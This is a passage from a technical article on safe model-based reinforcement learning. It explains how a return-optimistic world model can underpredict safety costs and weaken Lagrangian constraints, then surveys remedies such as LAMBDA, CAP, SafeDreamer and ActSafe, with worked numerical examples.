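ROMBRL also changes how the policy learns. RAMBO updates the policy as if the model were fixed, then the model as if the policy were fixed. Chen and colleagues argue that this can be unstable and overcautious, since the worst model depends on the policy. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the policy is chosen first, taking into account how the model will respond. The policy's gradient therefore includes a correction for how the worst-case model would change. The algorithm can also adjust the weight on the KL term during training, raising it when the model exceeds the limit and lowering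 it otherwise.

They prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of another policy whose behaviour the data cover. The bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ)² multiplied by the square root of 4ε plus terms that shrink with more data. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, and with ideal coverage, the 4ε part alone gives 200, although returns cannot exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For continuous states, the result that sets ε also assumes that the number of records for every state-action pair in the data grows without limit, but real datasets usually contain each exact pair only once. The bound explains the design but is of little use for judging any particular trained policy.

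Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL on twelve simulated robot tasks with added noise and three tasks of controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, and they report that it had the best results of the methods compared. Without noise, it matched the strongest methods and outperformed RAMBO. These experiments test robustness to small disturbances, one benefit of training against unfavourable models, but they do not measure how much flattery the training prevents.

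### What removing the return term shows

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO with and without the return-lowering term on twelve datasets of simulated walking and running. Each score is on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, and the twelve scores added up to 826 with the term and 694 without it. On six maze datasets, the totals were 67 with the term and 46 without it, and all the model-based methods did much worse than the best model-free ones.

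The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings, one of which had the return term switched off, and reported the best result. They could therefore drop the term wherever it lowered the score, as it did on some datasets. When they chose the setting from the training data alone and reran the experiments, the total on the walking and running tasks was 786. That is a fairer figure to compare with 694, and the pessimistic model still scores higher.

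The experiment removes the return term and keeps the likelihood term, so it doesn't measure how much the likelihood term contributes. The argument for including the likelihood term comes from the loss itself. Rigter and colleagues note that without this term, training could change the model arbitrarily as long as the policy's return fell. The model would probably come to predict that every action leads to the worst state the network can represent, just as the degenerate flattering model predicts the best state for every action.

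## What an optimistic model does to safety constraints

RAMBO's pessimism protects return, but return can leave out harm such as collisions or damage to a robot's joints. Constrained reinforcement learning measures this harm separately by giving each step a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent should maximise expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. A flattering model changes the predicted cost as well as the predicted return, and a lower bound on real return does not limit the change in predicted cost.

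### Turning a limit into a price

Most algorithms in this field treat the limit as a price on cost. They train the policy to maximise

return − λ · (expected cost − d)

and then adjust the price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ · (expected cost − d)),

where μ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the expected cost exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, use this rule in LAMBDA, an agent that learns inside a world model similar to Dreamer's. LAMBDA takes the expected cost from imagined runs, so the rule depends on how well the model predicts cost.

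### A valid bound and a broken limit

Suppose outcome B in the risky/safe example also has a cost of 1, while G and the safe action have a cost of 0. The cost limit is 0.3, and the safe action now gives a reward of 2. The risky action has a real return of 2.8 and a real cost of 0.8. The best policy within the limit takes the risky action 37.5% of the time, which gives a cost of 0.3 and a return of 2.3.

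The model that maximises the joint objective gives B a probability of 0.286. The risky action then scores log 2.8 and the safe action log 2, so the objective ranks their returns correctly. But the model predicts a cost of 0.286 for the risky action, which is within the limit, so a policy that always takes it appears safe. The bound of Eysenbach and colleagues still holds, but it covers only return, and no term like the realism penalty corrects the average cost.

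For a single step, the best model's predicted cost is

E_p[R·c]/E_p[R] = E_p[c] + Cov_p(R,c)/E_p[R],

where c is the cost and Cov is the covariance. The model therefore underestimates cost when costly outcomes tend to have low returns, as when a crash also ends the task. It overestimates cost when costly outcomes pay well, as speeding might. If G had the cost instead of B, the real cost would be 0.2 and the predicted cost 0.714, so the agent would avoid an action that the limit allows.

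### How the multiplier loses its effect

With accurate predictions, the risky action is worth 2.8 − 0.8λ and the safe one 2, so the policy switches from the risky action to the safe one when the multiplier λ passes 1. The multiplier rises by 0.5μ each time the policy takes the risky action and falls by 0.3μ each time it takes the safe one. It settles near 1, and the policy takes the risky action 37.5% of the time.

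With the flattering model, the policy switches to the safe action only at λ = 2.8, even if it scores return with the full joint objective. The multiplier λ also falls whichever action the policy takes, by 0.014μ per update for the risky action and 0.3μ for the safe one, where μ is the step size. Starting from λ = 1 with μ = 0.1, it reaches zero after about 700 updates. The policy takes the risky action throughout, at a real cost of 0.8, while the predicted cost stays within the limit.

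Updating the multiplier on real cost breaks this loop. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji et al., 2023) describes one variant that updates it using the cost of each real episode and another that uses imagined cost. In the example, real feedback raises the multiplier to about 2.8, which makes up for the underestimated cost, and the policy again settles on taking the risky action 37.5% of the time.

This correction takes time and requires real violations. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the multiplier takes 56 updates to reach 2.8, compared with 20 to reach 1 under accurate predictions. If the model gave B a probability of 0.01 and the return scores stayed the same, the multiplier would have to reach 80, and with a probability of zero, no multiplier would be high enough.

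### Cost inside the joint objective

A designer might instead subtract the cost from the reward in the joint objective, replacing r with r − λc. That objective also trains the model, so the model can raise its score by predicting fewer costly states. In the example, the best model gives B a probability of 0.8(1 − λ)/(2.8 − 0.8λ).

| λ | Predicted cost of the risky action | Real cost | Joint objective, converted | Real return minus λ × real cost |
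|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.8 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.8 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 | 0.8 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

For any fixed multiplier λ in the table, the objective gives the penalised return exactly. But the predicted cost falls as λ rises, so if λ is adjusted using this prediction, it falls faster the higher it is.

Imposing the limit directly on the imagined cost has a similar flaw. If the limit is 0.1, the algorithm can meet it by lowering the predicted probability of B to 0.1, which reduces the converted objective from 2.80 to 2.53. That still exceeds the safe action's score of 2, so the policy's behaviour doesn't change. The realism penalty is too weak to prevent this, and it is even weaker when the costly outcome is rare.

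The logarithm also requires positive rewards, but the penalised reward of B is zero at λ = 1 and negative above that. Adding a constant to every reward avoids this and, as before, reduces the flattery. With a constant of 10, the predicted cost is 0.69 at λ = 0, so the multiplier rises as it should. It settles near 1, where the predicted cost is 0.67. The policy then takes the risky action 45% of the time, at a real cost of 0.36, only slightly over the limit. But the multiplier has no fixed maximum, so a constant that is large enough at first may later be too small.

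VMBPO's objective has no logarithm, so it can handle negative rewards. But it still favors models that underpredict costs, because each unit of λ multiplies the model's odds of a costly outcome by exp(−η).

### Measuring cost on real transitions

The most direct remedy is to estimate the safety cost from real attempts instead of from the optimistic model. After 100 attempts at the risky action, the estimate would be about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.04. Rare harm requires more data. Showing with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a violation.

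Recorded data can replace some of these attempts. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a method that trains a policy inside an ensemble of learned dynamics models. The method then checks the policy's cost by high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which uses runs of an earlier policy to bound the cost of a new one. With a chosen probability, the new policy's cost is no higher than the initial policy's. This guarantee ensures safety only if the initial policy was safe.

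A cost-value network trained on real transitions can also help, depending on where the algorithm evaluates it. If the network takes the current state and action as input, it learns that the risky action has an average cost of 0.8. If the algorithm evaluates it at imagined next states, the network correctly gives B a cost of 1, but the model generates B only 28.6% of the time.

*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) uses the model only to predict how cost will change when the policy is updated. It bounds the new policy's cost by the sum of the current policy's real cost, the predicted change and an error term. The error term is zero if the policy does not change, however inaccurate the model is.

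In the example, suppose the policy takes the risky action 30% of the time, at a measured cost of 0.24, and each update can raise that share by at most 10 percentage points. The flattering model predicts a cost of 0.27 after the next update, so an algorithm that ignores the error term accepts the update. The real cost rises to 0.32, and the next measurement detects the violation while it is still small.

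### Reweighting imagined costs

Multiplying each imagined cost by the ratio p/q also corrects the average. For B the ratio is 0.8/0.286 = 2.8, which raises the average from 0.286 to the real cost of 0.8. But errors in the classifier carry over to the corrected cost. If the classifier outputs 0.51 or less for B instead of 0.74, the estimated cost falls to 0.3 or less and the risky action again appears to be within the limit.

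Samples from a flattering model are also poor for estimating cost. DAM, the return-weighted method from 2021 that Wei and colleagues describe, aims for the same p·R model because that model gives reweighted returns the lowest variance. In the example, every reweighted return is 2.8, but the reweighted costs are either 2.8 or 0. Their variance is 1.6, ten times that of samples from an accurate model. The best model for estimating cost would always generate B.

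The ratios multiply along a run, so the variance of their product grows quickly. Over 15 independent risky choices, the variance reaches about 260,000, although the product still averages 1. Reweighting also cannot recover an outcome that the model never generates.

### Separate and cautious cost models

Training the cost model on likelihood alone does not help if that model only predicts the cost of a given next state. It would learn that B has a cost of 1, but the dynamics model would still generate B too rarely. The cost forecast needs its own dynamics model, which the algorithm trains without any return term. With enough data, this second model predicts 0.8. Using a second model requires extra computation, and its accidental errors can still mislead the policy.

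LAMBDA handles those errors by estimating return and cost separately, so the agent can be optimistic about reward without becoming optimistic about safety. It draws five versions of its world model from an approximate distribution over the model's parameters, then uses the highest predicted return and the highest predicted cost, which can come from different versions. Applied to the earlier set of models close to the likelihood fit, this approach would predict a return of 4.09 and a cost of 0.905 for the same action.

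Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a margin to the predicted cost. They prove that if the margin covers the model's error, any policy that meets the limit inside the model also meets it in the environment. For finite problems, they derive a very cautious margin that covers the error with high probability. With 64 states, four actions and 95% confidence, its allowance for the model's error is 0.89 after 100 tries of an action and 0.09 after 10,000, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error.

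The practical method, CAP, therefore uses a smaller margin, which in finite problems is κ/√n, where n is the number of tries. CAP raises κ when the real cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. This feedback could also counter flattery, although κ would have to keep growing as n increased.

An ensemble without real feedback is less reliable, because more data reduces the disagreement between models but not their flattery. Suppose five flattering models each learn from their own 20 attempts at the risky action. The highest of their predicted costs averages about 0.51 and exceeds the limit 93% of the time, so the algorithm usually detects the danger. With 10,000 attempts each, the highest prediction averages 0.29 and exceeds the limit only about 2% of the time. Taking the highest cost from an ensemble therefore protects mainly against errors caused by too little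 data, and the models should be trained on an objective that does not reward underpredicting costs.

Stronger safety guarantees also depend on the model's error margins. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) requires a policy's cost to stay within the limit under the worst model still consistent with the data. The agent starts from policies known to be safe and explores where its model is most uncertain, gradually expanding the set of policies it can certify. The guarantee holds only if the true dynamics lie within the model's error margins with high probability. A flattering model could violate this condition because its predictions would be centred on the wrong outcomes.

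ActSafe's theoretical cost bound is also very conservative for new policies. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a change in action moves the next state by at most the same amount. Changing every action by 0.001 then adds about 100 to the bound, which is the highest total cost the run could have.

### Evidence from safe reinforcement learning

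No published experiment appears to have trained a dynamics model on a constrained objective and compared its predicted cost with the real cost. The closest evidence comes from experiments on safe model-based methods that fit their models to recorded data. These experiments show how well the safeguards handle accidental errors, but not how well they would handle a model whose training rewards underestimating cost.

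LAMBDA is the most relevant case because it updates its multiplier using imagined cost. As et al. tested it on six simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The table compares the cost of the final policies with the average cost during training.

| Task | Real cost per episode after training | Cost per 1,000 steps during training |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 34 |
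| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46 |

The final policies met the cost limit on all six tasks, so a multiplier based on imagined cost can work when the model's training does not reward flattering the policy. But average costs during training were above 25 on five of the tasks, and the paper describes safety during learning as an open problem.

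LAMBDA also pushes its cost estimates upwards by using the highest of five models' predictions and by giving unsafe examples extra weight when training the network that predicts cost. Averaging over the five models made the policies less safe, but that test removed the optimism about return as well as the caution about cost. The published results include the real costs but not the imagined costs that controlled the multiplier.

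Ma and colleagues tested their margin more directly on 100 randomly generated grid worlds. With a margin of zero, the agent approached the best possible policy as data accumulated but violated the limit more often than any other version. With the adaptive margin, it came close to the best policy and never violated the limit. On an image-based car-racing task with a limit of zero, the adaptive version still violated the limit in about 93 of 200 training episodes, though its cost had fallen to 0.4 per episode by the end.

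Zanger and colleagues' method stayed within its limits slightly less consistently than model-free methods did, but it learned much faster and so did less harm overall. On a task in which a four-legged robot has to keep away from walls, the method's total cost before it reached a safe policy with good returns was about 18,000, compared with at least 385,000 for the model-free methods. The cost function was known in advance, which removed one source of error that many real tasks would have.

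SafeDreamer trains its world model on stored experience, and Huang and colleagues report that it achieves nearly zero cost on various simulated tasks. Its planner estimates an episode's cost by multiplying the average cost per step of a short imagined run by the episode's length. This avoids errors in the cost-value network but magnifies errors in the world model. With a 15-step run and a 1,000-step episode, an error of 0.1 in the run's total cost becomes an error of about 6.7 in the estimate for the episode.

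More recent methods differ in how much fresh cost data they use. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a DreamerV3 world model for driving on a fixed dataset and uses its imagined safety estimates to train the policy, so no new violations can correct the estimates during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) first trains a cost model on people's preferences, then obtains safety labels for a small number of new runs and adjusts the model so that its predicted violation rate matches the observed rate. Comparing the two rates could also expose a flattering dynamics model, if the predicted rate came from imagined runs and the observed rate from real ones.
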